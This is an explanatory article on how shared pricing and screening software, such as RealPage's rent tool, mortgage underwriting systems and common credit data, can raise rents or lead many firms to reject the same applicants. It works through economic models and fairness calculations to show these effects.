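# How many AI systems making similar decisions affect access to housing, credit and insurance

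## How shared software sets rents and judges applicants

Landlords, lenders and insurers decide whom to accept and what to charge. In the United States, software now informs both decisions, and competing firms often get it from the same few companies. A landlord with several thousand apartments may set its rents each morning using a program that the landlord across the street also uses. A mortgage lender evaluates applications using a credit score and an underwriting system that most of its competitors also rely on.

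Landlords use separate products to set rents and to judge applicants, and the two could do harm in different ways. A landlord can use either one without the other. A *shared pricing tool* is software from one vendor that recommends prices to several competing firms. In rental housing, vendors sell it as revenue management software, and the concern is that tenants in general pay more. A *shared screening tool* is a score or model that several firms use to decide whom to accept, and the concern is that they all refuse the same person. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, assessed the two kinds of tool separately in *Rental Housing* (2025).

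### A landlord's daily rent

The most detailed public description of how software recommends a rent comes from *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), an antitrust case that the Department of Justice and ten states brought against RealPage, the largest vendor, and six landlords. The description is what the plaintiffs alleged as of January 2025. RealPage has since agreed, in a settlement proposed that November, to limits on its use of landlords' data, so the software may no longer work as described.

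Every night RealPage collected data from each building: the rent on every lease after discounts, the length of the lease, the features of the apartment, and the number of people who had visited or applied. Much of this was *nonpublic data*, such as signed rents and vacancies, which competitors cannot see in advertisements. RealPage's two main pricing programs covered about 3 million apartments, but it pooled data across landlords on more than 16 million, because landlords who bought its other products had also agreed to share their data.

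The program then forecast how many apartments in each building would fall vacant and how many applications would arrive. It compared the forecast with actual leasing for each floor plan (say, the one-bedroom apartments) and recommended a new rent when the two differed. To set the size of the change, it estimated how many leases the building would gain or lose at each possible price, based partly on signed leases at similar buildings nearby. It could recommend a rent above the maximum those buildings were getting, but never one below a smoothed minimum of their rents.

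The Department and RealPage disagree about how much rivals' data mattered. According to the Department, the program recommended changing a building's rents when competitors' rents had moved, even if the building's own leasing was on track. RealPage says in a statement reproduced in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) that a building's own rents and vacancies take priority in deciding whether the rent goes up or down, and that the pooled data help to set the size of the change.

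A property manager reviewed the recommendations by 9:30 each morning and could accept them, keep the previous day's rent, or enter a different figure. Accepting was easier because the manager could accept many recommendations at once but had to justify each rejection in writing, and a RealPage adviser who disagreed could take the matter to the manager's supervisor. Landlords could also let the program accept its own recommendations automatically, with default limits of a 3% change in a day or 8% in a week.

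McQuade (2025), in *Apartment Pricing in the Era of AI, Algorithms, and Big Data*, writes that landlords accept the software's recommendations at a "very high rate". The Department of Justice gives a lower average of 40–50% between January 2017 and June 2023, if acceptance means a final rent within 1% of the recommendation. More than 85% of final rents were within 5%, but this is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. Rents usually move by small steps, so a manager who ignored the software and kept yesterday's rent would often land within 5% as well. Even when a manager overrode the recommendation, the program still turned the manager's figure into a price for each apartment and lease length, and under one common setting it used rivals' expiring leases to do so.

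Not every such tool pools nonpublic data. Landlords using a third RealPage program mostly entered information about competitors that they had gathered themselves, often from public websites.

How much a tenant pays depends partly on whose profit the recommended rent is meant to maximize. Under *own-profit pricing*, each firm sets the price that is best for itself, given its rivals' prices. Under *joint-profit pricing*, prices are those that a single owner of all the firms would set to maximize total profit. The two differ because a landlord who raises the rent alone loses tenants to nearby buildings, which mostly doesn't happen when all landlords raise rents together. The economists Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that in ten US cities, a typical building that raises its rent by 1% on its own loses about 3.3% of its demand, but if every apartment building in the market does the same, total demand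 falls by only about 1.3%.

*Coordination* means prices are closer to joint-profit than to own-profit pricing, whether or not anyone agreed to it. *Collusion* is coordination that rests on an agreement, or on a strategy of rewarding and punishing rivals. Economists can rarely tell from prices alone which kind of pricing produced them, because high rents can also come from high costs or strong demand. They therefore use a *conduct test*, a statistical comparison of whether own-profit or joint-profit pricing better explains the observed prices.

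### A mortgage application

Screening tools are older and more familiar. One is the credit score, a number that ranks people by how likely they are to repay. A statistical formula computes it from a person's borrowing record, which companies called credit bureaus keep.

Mortgage lenders first check an applicant's credit score. Most US lenders plan to sell the loan to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages and package them for investors. These companies set the terms, and Fannie Mae's *General Requirements for Credit Scores* (2026) requires a credit score for most of the loans it buys.

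The lender next enters the application into an automated underwriting system, software that estimates the loan's risk and checks the loan against the loan buyer's rules. Fannie Mae's system, Desktop Underwriter, weighs the borrower's finances and credit history along with the loan terms and the property. According to Fannie Mae, no single factor determines the result. "Approve/Eligible" means the risk is acceptable and Fannie Mae will buy the loan if the lender has met its conditions. "Approve/Ineligible" means the risk is acceptable but the loan fails another of Fannie Mae's purchase rules. "Refer with Caution" means the system does not approve the risk.

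None of these results is formally a refusal. The lender makes the final decision and may keep a loan on its own books or use another system, according to GAO's *Property Technology for Homebuying* (2025). But Fannie Mae officials and an industry group told GAO that the two companies' systems dominate the market because nonbank lenders sell most of their loans to the two companies. These lenders have little reason to make a loan they can't sell. So a borrower who gets "Refer with Caution" from one lender may well get it from the next, even though each lender makes its own decision.

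When many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models so alike that they make the same errors, economists and computer scientists call it *algorithmic monoculture*. Mortgage lending has recently become a little less uniform. In September 2026 the federal regulator let all lenders that sell loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac use VantageScore 4.0, a competitor to the long-dominant FICO score (Once, 2026, *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*). That month 37% of the applications in Fannie Mae's system included a VantageScore, according to *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026). As of late September, the two companies had not yet adopted FICO's own newer model, 10T (Sinnock, 2026, *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore*).

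A second formula helps less if both formulas use the same files. If a bureau records a debt against the wrong person, the mistake can lower both of that person's scores. This leads to *correlated errors*, meaning that different models make errors about the same people more often than they would by chance.

Landlords screen applicants in a similar way. A screening company compiles a report from credit history, criminal and eviction records and proof of income, and may add a score or a recommendation. These records can also be wrong. GAO counted about 26,700 complaints about tenant screening to the federal consumer finance regulator between January 2019 and September 2022, of which about 17,200 concerned inaccurate information. People complain when something has gone wrong, so these figures don't measure how common errors are among all reports. An applicant who pays to apply to a second landlord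 may be screened with a report that contains the same error.

### A home insurance quote

Insurers decide both whether to accept an applicant and how much to charge. A person seeking a home insurance quote supplies an address and a few personal details, and the insurer buys much of the remaining information from vendors: the age and size of the house, the condition of the roof, past claims, the likely cost of rebuilding, and an estimate of losses from storms or wildfire. In most states the insurer can also buy a credit-based insurance score, which uses a person's borrowing record to predict claims.

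The insurer first applies its underwriting rules, which may exclude, for example, houses with roofs over a certain age. If the house passes, a rating formula sets the premium, typically by multiplying a base amount by a series of factors. In an invented example, a base of $1,500, a factor of 1.2 for an old roof and a factor of 0.9 for a record without claims give a premium of $1,620. State regulators oversee these formulas, and in many states they review them before an insurer may use them.

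Two insurers with different formulas can still use the same data vendor. If the vendor wrongly lists a sound roof as worn out, one insurer may charge more and the other may refuse coverage, both because of the same mistake.

### Why firms buy from the same few vendors

Firms use the same vendors mainly because of data. A landlord knows its own leases but not its neighbours', and an insurer that covers a few thousand houses in a county may go years without a major fire. A vendor that serves many firms has data on far more cases, which improves its product and attracts more firms. In testimony and documents that the Department of Justice draws on, one landlord's executive saw an advantage in using RealPage's software where nearby buildings also used it, because the shared data were accurate and timely. RealPage estimates that it has at least 80% of the market for this kind of software.

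In mortgage lending, the choice of underwriting model depends more on who buys the loans than on the quality of the data. Even if a lender built a better model than Fannie Mae's, it would still have to run Fannie Mae's to sell loans to the company.

*Penetration*, the share of a local market that uses the same tool, is a more useful measure of what a renter faces than national market share. McQuade cites a Seattle ZIP code in which ten management firms controlled 70% of the apartments and all ten used RealPage's software. If they used it to price all their buildings, penetration there was around 70%, far above the national average.

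### Why necessities are different

Landlords adopted revenue management software after airlines and hotels did. A traveller who dislikes the price can often stay at home, but a tenant has to live somewhere. When all the large apartment buildings raise their rents, demand does fall, because some tenants can move to a house or a relative's spare room. Moving is expensive, though, and many tenants cannot afford a rent increase. According to census figures that McQuade cites, over 21 million renter households, nearly half the US total, spent more than 30% of their income on housing in 2023.

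Being refused housing or insurance also has more serious consequences than being refused credit for a sofa. Someone whom every landlord refuses may end up without a home. Because mortgage lenders generally require home insurance, a refusal by insurers can also stop a purchase that a lender was willing to finance. When every firm a person applies to refuses them, it is called *systemic rejection*.

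Some refusals are correct because the applicant would not have paid. The *false-negative rate* measures mistaken refusals, as the share of people who would have repaid a loan or paid rent but whom the model refuses. A firm with plenty of applicants loses little by refusing a good one, and it never learns of the mistake because nobody observes whether a rejected tenant would have paid. Most of the harm falls on the applicant, and it is fairly small if the next firm accepts them but large if that firm refuses them too.

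### What AI agents do in leasing and lending

Most of the tools described so far are not what people in 2026 usually mean by AI. A credit score comes from a fixed formula that always gives the same number for the same file. GAO found that Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems did not use AI to decide whether a loan was eligible, although some of their inputs, such as estimates of home values, came from machine learning (statistical models that derive their rules from data). RealPage's newer program also used machine learning to forecast supply and demand.

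Landlords and lenders have more recently begun using language-model agents. A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and an agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can carry out a task in several steps. In leasing, agents answer enquiries, book viewings and chase missing documents. In lending, they read pay slips and bank statements, summarise files for human underwriters and deal with customers. Unlike a scoring system, an agent may respond differently to the same file on two occasions, or after a firm rewords its instructions.

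AI adoption has been fast, but the available figures are broad. Arbor Realty Trust's *How AI is Poised to Benefit Multifamily* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed commercial property managers using AI of any kind, for any purpose, rose from 20% to 58%. For finance, the best source is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a worldwide survey that included 352 financial firms. Of these, 52% were adopting agents, though more than half of that group were still running pilots. 54% were at least piloting AI for credit risk modelling, which can include older machine learning as well as language models. These percentages are shares of firms rather than decisions, so a firm that lets an agent summarise one loan file in a hundred counts the same as one that uses agents throughout.

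Renters have started to use AI too. Berger (2026) reported in *AI Agents Are Changing How Renters Find Apartments* that apartment marketers are changing how they present listings online because so much search traffic now comes from AI systems.

Agents could also make firms more alike in a way that outsiders can't easily see. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 63% of the financial firms ran internal processes on language models or similar general-purpose models from outside suppliers, and that 76% used OpenAI's. Two lenders that buy from different software vendors might therefore still depend on the same underlying model. It would take testing to find out whether they would then refuse the same people, since each firm adds its own data and instructions.

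### Lawful firms and their combined effect

A firm is *individually compliant* when its own conduct, examined alone, breaks no rule. A landlord that decides independently to license pricing software, a lender that applies the same score to every applicant, and an insurer whose rating formula has its regulator's approval might each pass an inspection. But the inspections would reveal little about whether rents across the neighbourhood had moved towards joint-profit pricing, or whether six other lenders had already refused the applicant this lender turned down, because both depend on what other firms do. Can firms that are all individually compliant still together raise rents or exclude the same people, and how would anyone find out?

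## Economic theory: when a shared pricing tool raises prices

Economists describe three ways a shared pricing tool could change rents. With *faster response*, the software adjusts rents to changes in demand sooner than a manager would. With *pooled data*, it uses rivals' nonpublic data, so a landlord's rent reflects information that landlord doesn't have. With *joint-profit recommendations*, it recommends the rents that would be most profitable for a single owner of all the buildings using it. One product can do all three at once, but only the third is coordination. None of them requires software that learns by itself to keep prices high. Researchers have studied that kind of software mainly in experiments.

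### Two buildings on one street

An invented example shows how far apart own-profit and joint-profit rents can be. Two similar apartment buildings face each other. If building 1 charges a monthly rent of p₁ and building 2 charges p₂, the number of apartments building 1 can lease is

q₁ = 100 − 0.10p₁ + 0.05p₂

and building 2's demand is the mirror image. A landlord who raises the rent by $10 loses one tenant, and on average half of the tenants lost this way move across the street. Each leased apartment costs the landlord $400 a month, and for now both buildings have apartments to spare.

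Under own-profit pricing, a landlord who adds $1 to the rent gains a dollar from each of its q₁ tenants but loses a tenth of a tenant, and a tenant is worth p₁ − 400 a month. Profit peaks where the gain equals the loss:

100 − 0.10p₁ + 0.05p₂ = 0.10(p₁ − 400)

This simplifies to p₁ = 700 + 0.25p₂. The other landlord faces the same calculation, so the two rents are equal. Solving p = 700 + 0.25p gives a rent of about $933. Each building leases 53.3 apartments and earns about $28,440 a month.

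A single owner of both buildings wouldn't mind losing a tenant to the building across the street. If both rents rise by $1, each building loses only 0.05 of a tenant, so the condition becomes

100 − 0.05p = 0.05(p − 400)

and the rent is $1,200. Each building leases 40 apartments and earns $32,000. Joint-profit pricing therefore raises the rent by 29% and leaves a quarter fewer households in the two buildings.

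Separate landlords would find $1,200 hard to sustain. If one of them charges it, the other earns the most by charging 700 + 0.25 × 1,200 = $1,000, which leases 60 apartments and earns $36,000. The landlord who stayed at $1,200 leases only 30 and earns $24,000. Because of this temptation to undercut, cartels usually need some way to detect and punish members who do it.

### What each channel does to rents and vacancies

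Calder-Wang and Kim predict how buildings that use the software should compare with others in the same market, both under faster response and under joint-profit recommendations. The two-building example reproduces their predictions.

If the software helps landlords respond faster to changes in demand, users have lower rents and fuller buildings than non-users in a slump, and higher rents and emptier buildings in a boom. When demand falls, so that the 100 in the equation becomes 90, a landlord with the software cuts the rent to $883 and leases 48.3 apartments. A landlord without it is slow to notice, keeps charging $933 and leases 40.8. When demand rises, so that the 100 becomes 110, the user charges $983 and leases 58.3 apartments, while the slower landlord still charges $933 and leases 65.8.

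If the second landlord adopts the software too, both charge $867 and lease 46.7 apartments in the slump. The first landlord's rent and occupancy both fall, because it no longer picks up tenants from an overpriced neighbour. In the boom, its rent and occupancy both rise, to $1,000 and 60 apartments. So if the software only makes landlords respond faster, users' rents and occupancy rise or fall together as more landlords adopt it.

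By contrast, when a tool recommends rents that maximize its users' joint profit, users charge more and have more vacancies than non-users in both slumps and booms, and the difference grows as more landlords use the tool. The example can be extended to a market with many small buildings instead of two, with p₂ as the average rent. If nobody coordinates, the rent is again $933. If half the buildings set rents to maximize their joint profit, they charge about $1,024 and lease 46.8 apartments each, while the rest charge $946 and lease 54.6. If all the buildings do so, the rent is $1,200. Users' rents rise about twice as much when the second half of the market joins as when the first half does, because tenants have fewer independent landlords to turn to.

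The effect of pooled data is harder to predict. Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal (2026), in *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing*, model software that adjusts prices to short-lived changes in demand, with and without access to rivals' data. In the model, access makes each seller's price react more strongly to its own and its rivals' demand, and sellers' prices move more closely together. Sharing data hurts consumers, and it hurts them more when one vendor designs everyone's software than when each firm designs its own. Total welfare, which also counts firms' profits, falls with a common vendor but rises when firms design their own.

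Pooled data may also contain errors that affect every firm using it. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) models two firms that predict which customers would pay a high price. If both firms buy data from the same third party, they may misjudge the same customers. When both overestimate what a customer would pay, that customer gets two high quotes.

The table compares buildings that use a shared pricing tool with similar buildings that don't.

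| Channel | In a boom | In a slump | As penetration rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster response | Higher rent, lower occupancy | Lower rent, higher occupancy | Users' rent and occupancy both rise in a boom and both fall in a slump |
| Pooled data | Higher rent, probably lower occupancy | Lower rent, probably higher occupancy | Users' rents move more closely together; economists disagree about the average |
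| Joint-profit recommendations | Higher rent, lower occupancy | Higher rent, lower occupancy | Users' rent rises and their occupancy falls |

High rents during a boom are therefore weak evidence of coordination, since all three channels can produce them. Slumps are a better test for faster response, because only a tool that tracks demand would lead users to charge less than their neighbours. The best sign of joint-profit recommendations is that users' rents rise and their occupancy falls as more local landlords adopt the software. Calder-Wang and Kim warn that this pattern isn't conclusive. Costs could have risen most in neighbourhoods where many landlords happen to use the software, and higher costs also raise rents and reduce occupancy.

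They point to another complication: some managers used to follow a rule of thumb to keep the building full, which can mean charging less than the rent that maximizes the landlord's own profit. Software that corrects this habit raises rents even if each landlord's rent is set without regard to other landlords' profits.

### When buildings are nearly full

So far each landlord could lease as many apartments as tenants wanted. Suppose instead that each building has only 45 apartments. At $933, more than 53 households want to live in each building, so both landlords can raise rents and still fill every apartment. When both charge the same rent p, demand for each building is 100 − 0.05p, which equals 45 at a rent of $1,100.

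Neither landlord gains by raising its rent alone. A landlord charging $1,110 would lease 44 apartments and earn $31,240, compared with $31,500 at $1,100. Some of the tenants it loses would come back after finding the other building full, but too few to make the increase profitable. A single owner of both buildings would still charge $1,200, since it would lease only 40 apartments per building at that rent. The gap between the rent that maximizes each landlord's own profit and the rent that maximizes their joint profit has shrunk from $267 to $100.

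With 40 apartments in each building, the same step, 100 − 0.05p = 40, gives an own-profit rent of $1,200, which equals the joint-profit rent.

| Apartments per building | Own-profit rent (apartments leased) | Joint-profit rent (apartments leased) | Extra monthly profit per building from joint pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $933 (53.3) | $1,200 (40) | $3,556 |
| 45 | $1,100 (45) | $1,200 (40) | $500 |
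| 40 | $1,200 (40) | $1,200 (40) | $0 |
| 40, after demand falls from 100 to 90 | $1,000 (40) | $1,100 (35) | $500 |

Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*, build a much more detailed model on this idea, in which renters arrive at random, stay for an uncertain time and leave, and a full building is not available to the next renter. They compute rents under three arrangements: each landlord sees only its own occupancy, each sees everyone's occupancy, or all of them maximize joint profit. As occupancy rises, a landlord who raises the rent loses fewer tenants to rivals, because fewer rivals have room for them. When occupancy is high, landlords therefore already charge nearly what a single owner would, and coordination raises rents only slightly.

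*Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, an article for a wider audience by Doane, Froeb and colleagues, applies this to the US rental market. Average apartment occupancy was 94.3% in February 2026, and at that level they call the gain from coordination "tiny". They contrast apartments with German petrol stations, which can serve drivers who leave a rival, and where margins rose by roughly 28% in two-station markets when both stations adopted pricing algorithms. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate a small effect on US rents, about $25 a month, which Doane and colleagues would expect when buildings are nearly full. The article discloses that Froeb and Tschantz have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

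Limited capacity can close the gap between own-profit and joint-profit rents, but high occupancy doesn't guarantee that it has. With 45 apartments per building, landlords who each maximize their own profit fill every apartment, yet joint-profit pricing would still add $100 to the rent. The gap closes only when a single owner of all the buildings would also want to fill every apartment. Whether American landlords are in that position depends on how demand responds to rents, so it can't be determined from an occupancy rate.

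Occupancy is also partly the landlords' choice. In the example with 45 apartments, the joint-profit rent leaves five empty in each building, so landlords can reach that rent despite their limited space by holding units back. A market at 94% occupancy might have been at 97% if landlords had priced independently. Froeb and colleagues allow for this by letting landlords in their model leave apartments empty. But because coordination can itself lower occupancy, the observed rate isn't an independent measure of how much landlords stand to gain from coordinating.

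The argument weakens further where vacancies are higher. The last row of the table shows a fall in demand in the market with 40 apartments per building. Landlords who price independently cut the rent to $1,000 and stay full, while a single owner cuts it only to $1,100 and leaves five apartments in each building empty. At normal demand, the two rents were the same. The national average occupancy of 94.3% also includes newly built districts and weak local markets where landlords have many more empty apartments.

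Doane and colleagues suggest asking whether the higher price is "big enough to bother sustaining". But a small gain for landlords can come with a much larger loss for tenants. With 45 apartments per building, joint pricing raises each landlord's profit by less than 2%, while rent rises by 9% and five households per building have to live elsewhere. Landlords plausibly wouldn't risk an illegal agreement for so little, but they wouldn't have to organize anything if software recommended the higher rent by default.

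A landlord may leave an apartment vacant without colluding with anyone, because leasing it today means giving up the chance to lease it next week to someone who would pay more. Economists call the value of that chance *option value*. Renters have alleged in court that landlords held rents above market levels even as vacancies rose, and according to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), two courts found that this would have been irrational without collusion. Option value gives a landlord acting alone some reason to do it, but it explains a short vacancy between tenants better than a building that stays 10% empty through a long slump.

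### Can sharing occupancy data lower rents?

Doane and colleagues also make a claim that runs against most criticism of RealPage. If landlords share occupancy data, they say, rents can fall.

A landlord that sees only its own vacancies has to set a rent that suits its rivals' average situation. If it can also see theirs, it charges more when the rivals are full and less when they have many empty apartments, and the rivals do the same. Doane and colleagues compare this to two shops that each charge a single price and compete only for customers who live about halfway between them. If one shop starts offering discounts to people who live near the other, the other has to match them, and the average price falls. In their calculations, sharing occupancy data also lowers the average rent. They object that the settlement proposed in November 2025 would end this competition by limiting RealPage to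 data at least 12 months old.

They expect better forecasts to help tenants too. When future demand is less uncertain, landlords gain less by waiting for a higher-paying tenant, so they fill more apartments at lower rents. For the same reason, they expect large landlords, whose vacancies average out over many apartments, to charge less than small ones.

The result on data sharing depends on the setting. In *Dynamic Pricing with Uncertain Capacities*, Janssen, Garcia and Shopova study markets such as airlines and hotels, where sellers don't know how many seats or rooms their rivals have left. They find that this uncertainty severely limits sellers' market power, and that exchanging information about capacity hurts consumers. Apartments differ because a leased unit eventually returns to the market, which may explain the opposite result. Still, because the two models of limited capacity predict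 opposite effects, neither is a safe guide to how pooled data affected actual rents.

The effect of sharing data also depends on how the software uses it. The claim that sharing lowers rents compares landlords who see only their own occupancy with landlords who see everyone's, and assumes that each landlord maximizes its own profit. A vendor could instead use the same data to recommend rents that maximize the landlords' combined profit, and tenants would then get no benefit from the extra competition that sharing would otherwise create.

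### What a software vendor would choose to sell

*The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (Harrington, 2022) addresses whether a vendor would want to recommend rents that maximize landlords' joint profit. It models a vendor that sells pricing software to two competing firms for a flat fee. The software can follow changes in demand that the firms can't track themselves. The vendor chooses the pricing rule and the fee, and each firm decides whether to buy. A firm that buys must charge whatever price the software recommends.

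Harrington shows that building a high average price into the software can reduce what landlords will pay for it, even if they earn more when they all use it. A landlord will pay at most the difference between its profit with the software and its profit without it while the rival uses it. Suppose the software in the two-building example always set a price of $1,200. A landlord who bought it would earn $32,000, but one who declined could undercut the other at $1,000 and earn $36,000.

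When demand varies enough, the vendor's best rule keeps the average price the same as under own-profit pricing but makes the price swing more. If demand in the example is strong (110) half the time and weak (90) the other half, landlords with their own demand-tracking software would charge $1,000 when demand is strong and $867 when it is weak. The vendor's software would charge $1,033 and $833, and the average would still be $933. A landlord without the software can't take advantage of these swings because it doesn't know when they happen. Tenants are worse off even though the average rent is the same, because landlords lease fewer apartments when demand is strong, which is when tenants value them most.

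If demand hardly varies, however, the vendor sells to at most one of the two firms and commits it to a higher average price. The other firm responds by raising its own price by less. Both prices end up above the own-profit level, even though the firms have no agreement.

Harrington's analysis depends heavily on two restrictions, imposed because a vendor that broke them could end up running a cartel. The fee can't depend on the firms' profits, and the software can't consider whether a firm's rival has also bought it. Without the second restriction, the vendor could have the software charge $1,200 when both landlords were customers and compete normally when only one was. An actual vendor knows who its customers are, so only the law or its own choice would stop it from using that knowledge.

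Landlords can also reject recommendations, which the 2022 model rules out. *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington and Ortner, 2025) allows for this. A landlord is then tempted to charge less than the recommended rent where demand is strong and more where it is weak, and the vendor deters this by threatening to cut off any customer who deviates. The average price again stays at the own-profit level, while price swings get larger as more firms adopt. Harrington and Ortner acknowledge that firms in their model follow every recommendation, which doesn't match RealPage's acceptance rate of 40–50%. The paper discloses that a defendant in private litigation over the use of a data analytics company had retained Harrington, and that nobody connected with that litigation funded the study.

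These results concern a vendor and landlords who act independently. If they have an agreement, Harrington expects the average price to rise. Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, explains why a vendor would be good at running such an agreement. It regularly receives its customers' actual prices, so it can see who is undercutting, and it can withdraw a service they value. Software that is more useful for legitimate pricing is also better suited to collusion, because landlords would lose more by giving it up and so will accept a higher markup before leaving. This loss is larger when demand varies more.

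Harrington proposes a test for whether firms that share a pricing tool have an agreement. If they do, their prices should rise as more firms adopt the tool; otherwise their average price shouldn't change. The test is useful, but rents that rose with adoption wouldn't prove that landlords had agreed. Harrington accepts in *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law* that a vendor may have an incentive to recommend prices above the competitive level without its customers' support or knowledge. Landlords who followed those recommendations in good faith could produce the same pattern.

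Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, consider a vendor that tries to maximize its customers' joint profit and controls what they know about demand. Firms are most tempted to undercut each other when demand is high, because there is more business to win. In their main model, the vendor does best by revealing demand accurately when it is below a certain level and otherwise revealing only that it is high. It always recommends the price a monopolist would charge given that information. As a result, prices fall with demand in slumps but stay rigid in booms, and are sometimes higher than a fully informed monopolist would set. Better demand data generally harm consumers in this setting, because the vendor withholds information that would trigger price cuts.

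In Harrington's model, by contrast, an independent vendor makes prices swing more in both directions. Rents that stopped rising partway through a boom would therefore fit better with a vendor that works for its customers as a group than with one that only sells software. Sugaya and Wolitzky consider the limited evidence on RealPage consistent with their mechanism. But in versions of their model with limited capacity, the vendor's best strategy may be to hide low demand instead, so the pattern isn't a reliable sign of collusion in apartment markets.

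### Separating better information from collusion

Rents can rise after landlords adopt a shared pricing tool because they learn more about demand from it, because they have begun to coordinate, or both. To distinguish these causes, a researcher would normally have to know what each landlord knew when setting the rent, and outsiders rarely have that information.

In a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) try to get around this by not assuming that landlords had any particular information. They use a concept called Bayes correlated equilibrium, which covers every outcome that could arise if each firm did the best it could with what it knew. They also restrict how landlords' beliefs can vary. Roughly, forecasts may vary less than actual demand does but must be right on average. They then work out which costs per apartment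 would make the observed rents consistent with each landlord maximizing its own profit, under at least one possible state of information. If only implausible costs would do so, better information can't explain the rents.

In the simplified two-building example, own-profit pricing at average demand and a cost of $400 gives a rent of $933. Suppose rents are $1,000 instead. Landlords might have costs of $500, or they might have costs of $400 and know that demand is 110. Calder-Wang and colleagues would place such a rent in a "gray zone", where sharper information is enough to explain it. A rent of $1,200 would require costs of $800, or demand of 140 with costs of $400. If demand never goes above 120 and costs never exceed $500, no information could make $1,200 the best choice for a landlord who considers only this month's profit. Calder-Wang and colleagues interpret rents that high as a sign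 that landlords are not undercutting each other because they expect rivals to punish it later.

That interpretation assumes landlords choose their rents deliberately. Landlords who accepted joint-profit recommendations without checking them could also end up charging $1,200, even without a threat of punishment.

The method also requires a believable range of costs, which is harder to establish when buildings are full. With 40 apartments per building, landlords who each maximize their own profit charge $1,200, although each apartment costs them only $400. Scarcity raises the rent as much as an extra $400 of cost would, and the option value of an empty apartment, which is the value of waiting to rent it, also raises the rent. Whether a given rent looks collusive therefore depends partly on how much of it the researchers attribute to scarcity and to the value of waiting.

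## Economic theory: when a shared screening tool shuts people out

Economists and computer scientists who study shared screening tools usually compare two extreme cases. In one, all firms use the same score. In the other, each firm makes its own assessment, and its errors are independent of other firms' errors. Researchers can find out how close real models come to either case only by measuring them.

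### Two lenders that both pass a fairness test

Fairness tests normally cover one lender at a time. A common test, *equal opportunity*, requires a lender to approve the same share of good borrowers (people who would repay) in each group, which makes its false-negative rate equal across groups. *Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz, 2025) shows that two lenders can both pass this test while good borrowers in one group are much more likely than those in the other to end up without a loan.

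Suppose two lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of the good borrowers in group A and 20% in group B. Both lenders have plenty of data on group A, so each builds its own model for that group, and the two models' errors are unrelated. Neither has enough data on group B, so both buy the same model from an outside company. In group A, the second lender refuses 20% of the good borrowers the first lender refused, so 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of good borrowers get no loan. In group B, both lenders refuse the same good borrowers, so 20% get no loan.

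If β is the false-negative rate, the gap between the groups is β − β² = β(1 − β), or 16 percentage points here. An inspector who checked each lender separately would find no difference between the groups.

Most pairs of models are neither unrelated nor identical. Let ρ be the correlation between two lenders' decisions on the good borrowers in a group, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are the same. The share of good borrowers whom both lenders refuse is then

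β₁β₂ + ρσ₁σ₂

where σ = √(β(1 − β)) is the standard deviation of a lender's yes-or-no decisions. With false-negative rates of 20%, σ₁σ₂ is 0.16, so a correlation of 0.5 leaves 4% + 8% = 12% of good borrowers without a loan. When both lenders pass the fairness test, β₁β₂ is the same for both groups and drops out of the comparison. The gap is

σ₁σ₂ × |ρ_A − ρ_B|

which gives 16 points again when one correlation is 0 and the other is 1. More accurate models make it smaller. With a false-negative rate of 5%, the gap would be at most 5 points, even in the worst case, where the lenders' errors never overlap in one group and always do in the other.

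The gap between the two groups grows with the number of lenders. In the example, it is β − βⁿ with n lenders. The share of good borrowers in group A who are left without a loan falls to 0.8% with three lenders and 0.03% with five, while the share in group B stays at 20%.

This comparison considers only whether a borrower gets at least one offer. Good borrowers in group B who get one offer always get a second, which could help them bargain over the interest rate. If the second offer were worth as much as the first, the two groups would be equally well off on average. That seems unlikely for housing or a mortgage, where the first acceptance matters far more than the second.

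A similar gap can appear without any shared model. Suppose everyone in group A can apply to both lenders, half of group B can apply to only one, and the lenders' errors are unrelated. Good borrowers who can apply to only one lender have a 20% chance of getting no loan, and those who can apply to both have a 4% chance, so 12% of good borrowers in group B get no loan, compared with 4% in group A. A gap in final outcomes therefore does not prove that lenders share a tool.

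Making each lender pass the test can also leave good borrowers without loans. In one of Gradwohl and colleagues' examples, one lender serves both groups and refuses some good borrowers in group B but none in group A. A second lender serves only group B and never refuses a good borrower. Every good borrower can therefore get a loan, but the first lender fails the test. Depending on the data, its best way to pass may be to start refusing good borrowers in group A too, and no other lender serves them.

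To find out how often such corrections do harm, Gradwohl and colleagues ran experiments on about 890,000 loans made through Lending Club, an online lending platform, between 2007 and 2015. They trained pairs of simple models to predict repayment, adjusted each model with standard fairness software, and checked whether the gap between two groups' chances of getting at least one offer had grown. The public data contain no demographic information, so they compared borrowers with and without a mortgage.

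When the models were trained on only 300 loans, the gap grew in nearly four out of five runs. With 100,000 loans, it grew in 30.0% of runs when the lenders used different types of model trained on the same loans, 15.6% when they used the same type trained on different loans, and 17.4% when both the model type and the loans differed. In a fourth experiment, where one lender served only people with mortgages, the effect disappeared with large training sets.

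These percentages show how often the gap grew but give little indication of its size. In the one run the paper describes in detail, the gap grew from 0.02 to 0.44 percentage points. The experiments are good evidence that checking lenders separately can miss or worsen a joint effect, especially when data are scarce. They don't show that the effect is large in actual lending.

### Separate models trained on the same data

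Lenders that build their own models can still make the same mistakes if they train them on the same records. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether one dataset can yield several accurate models that fail on different people.

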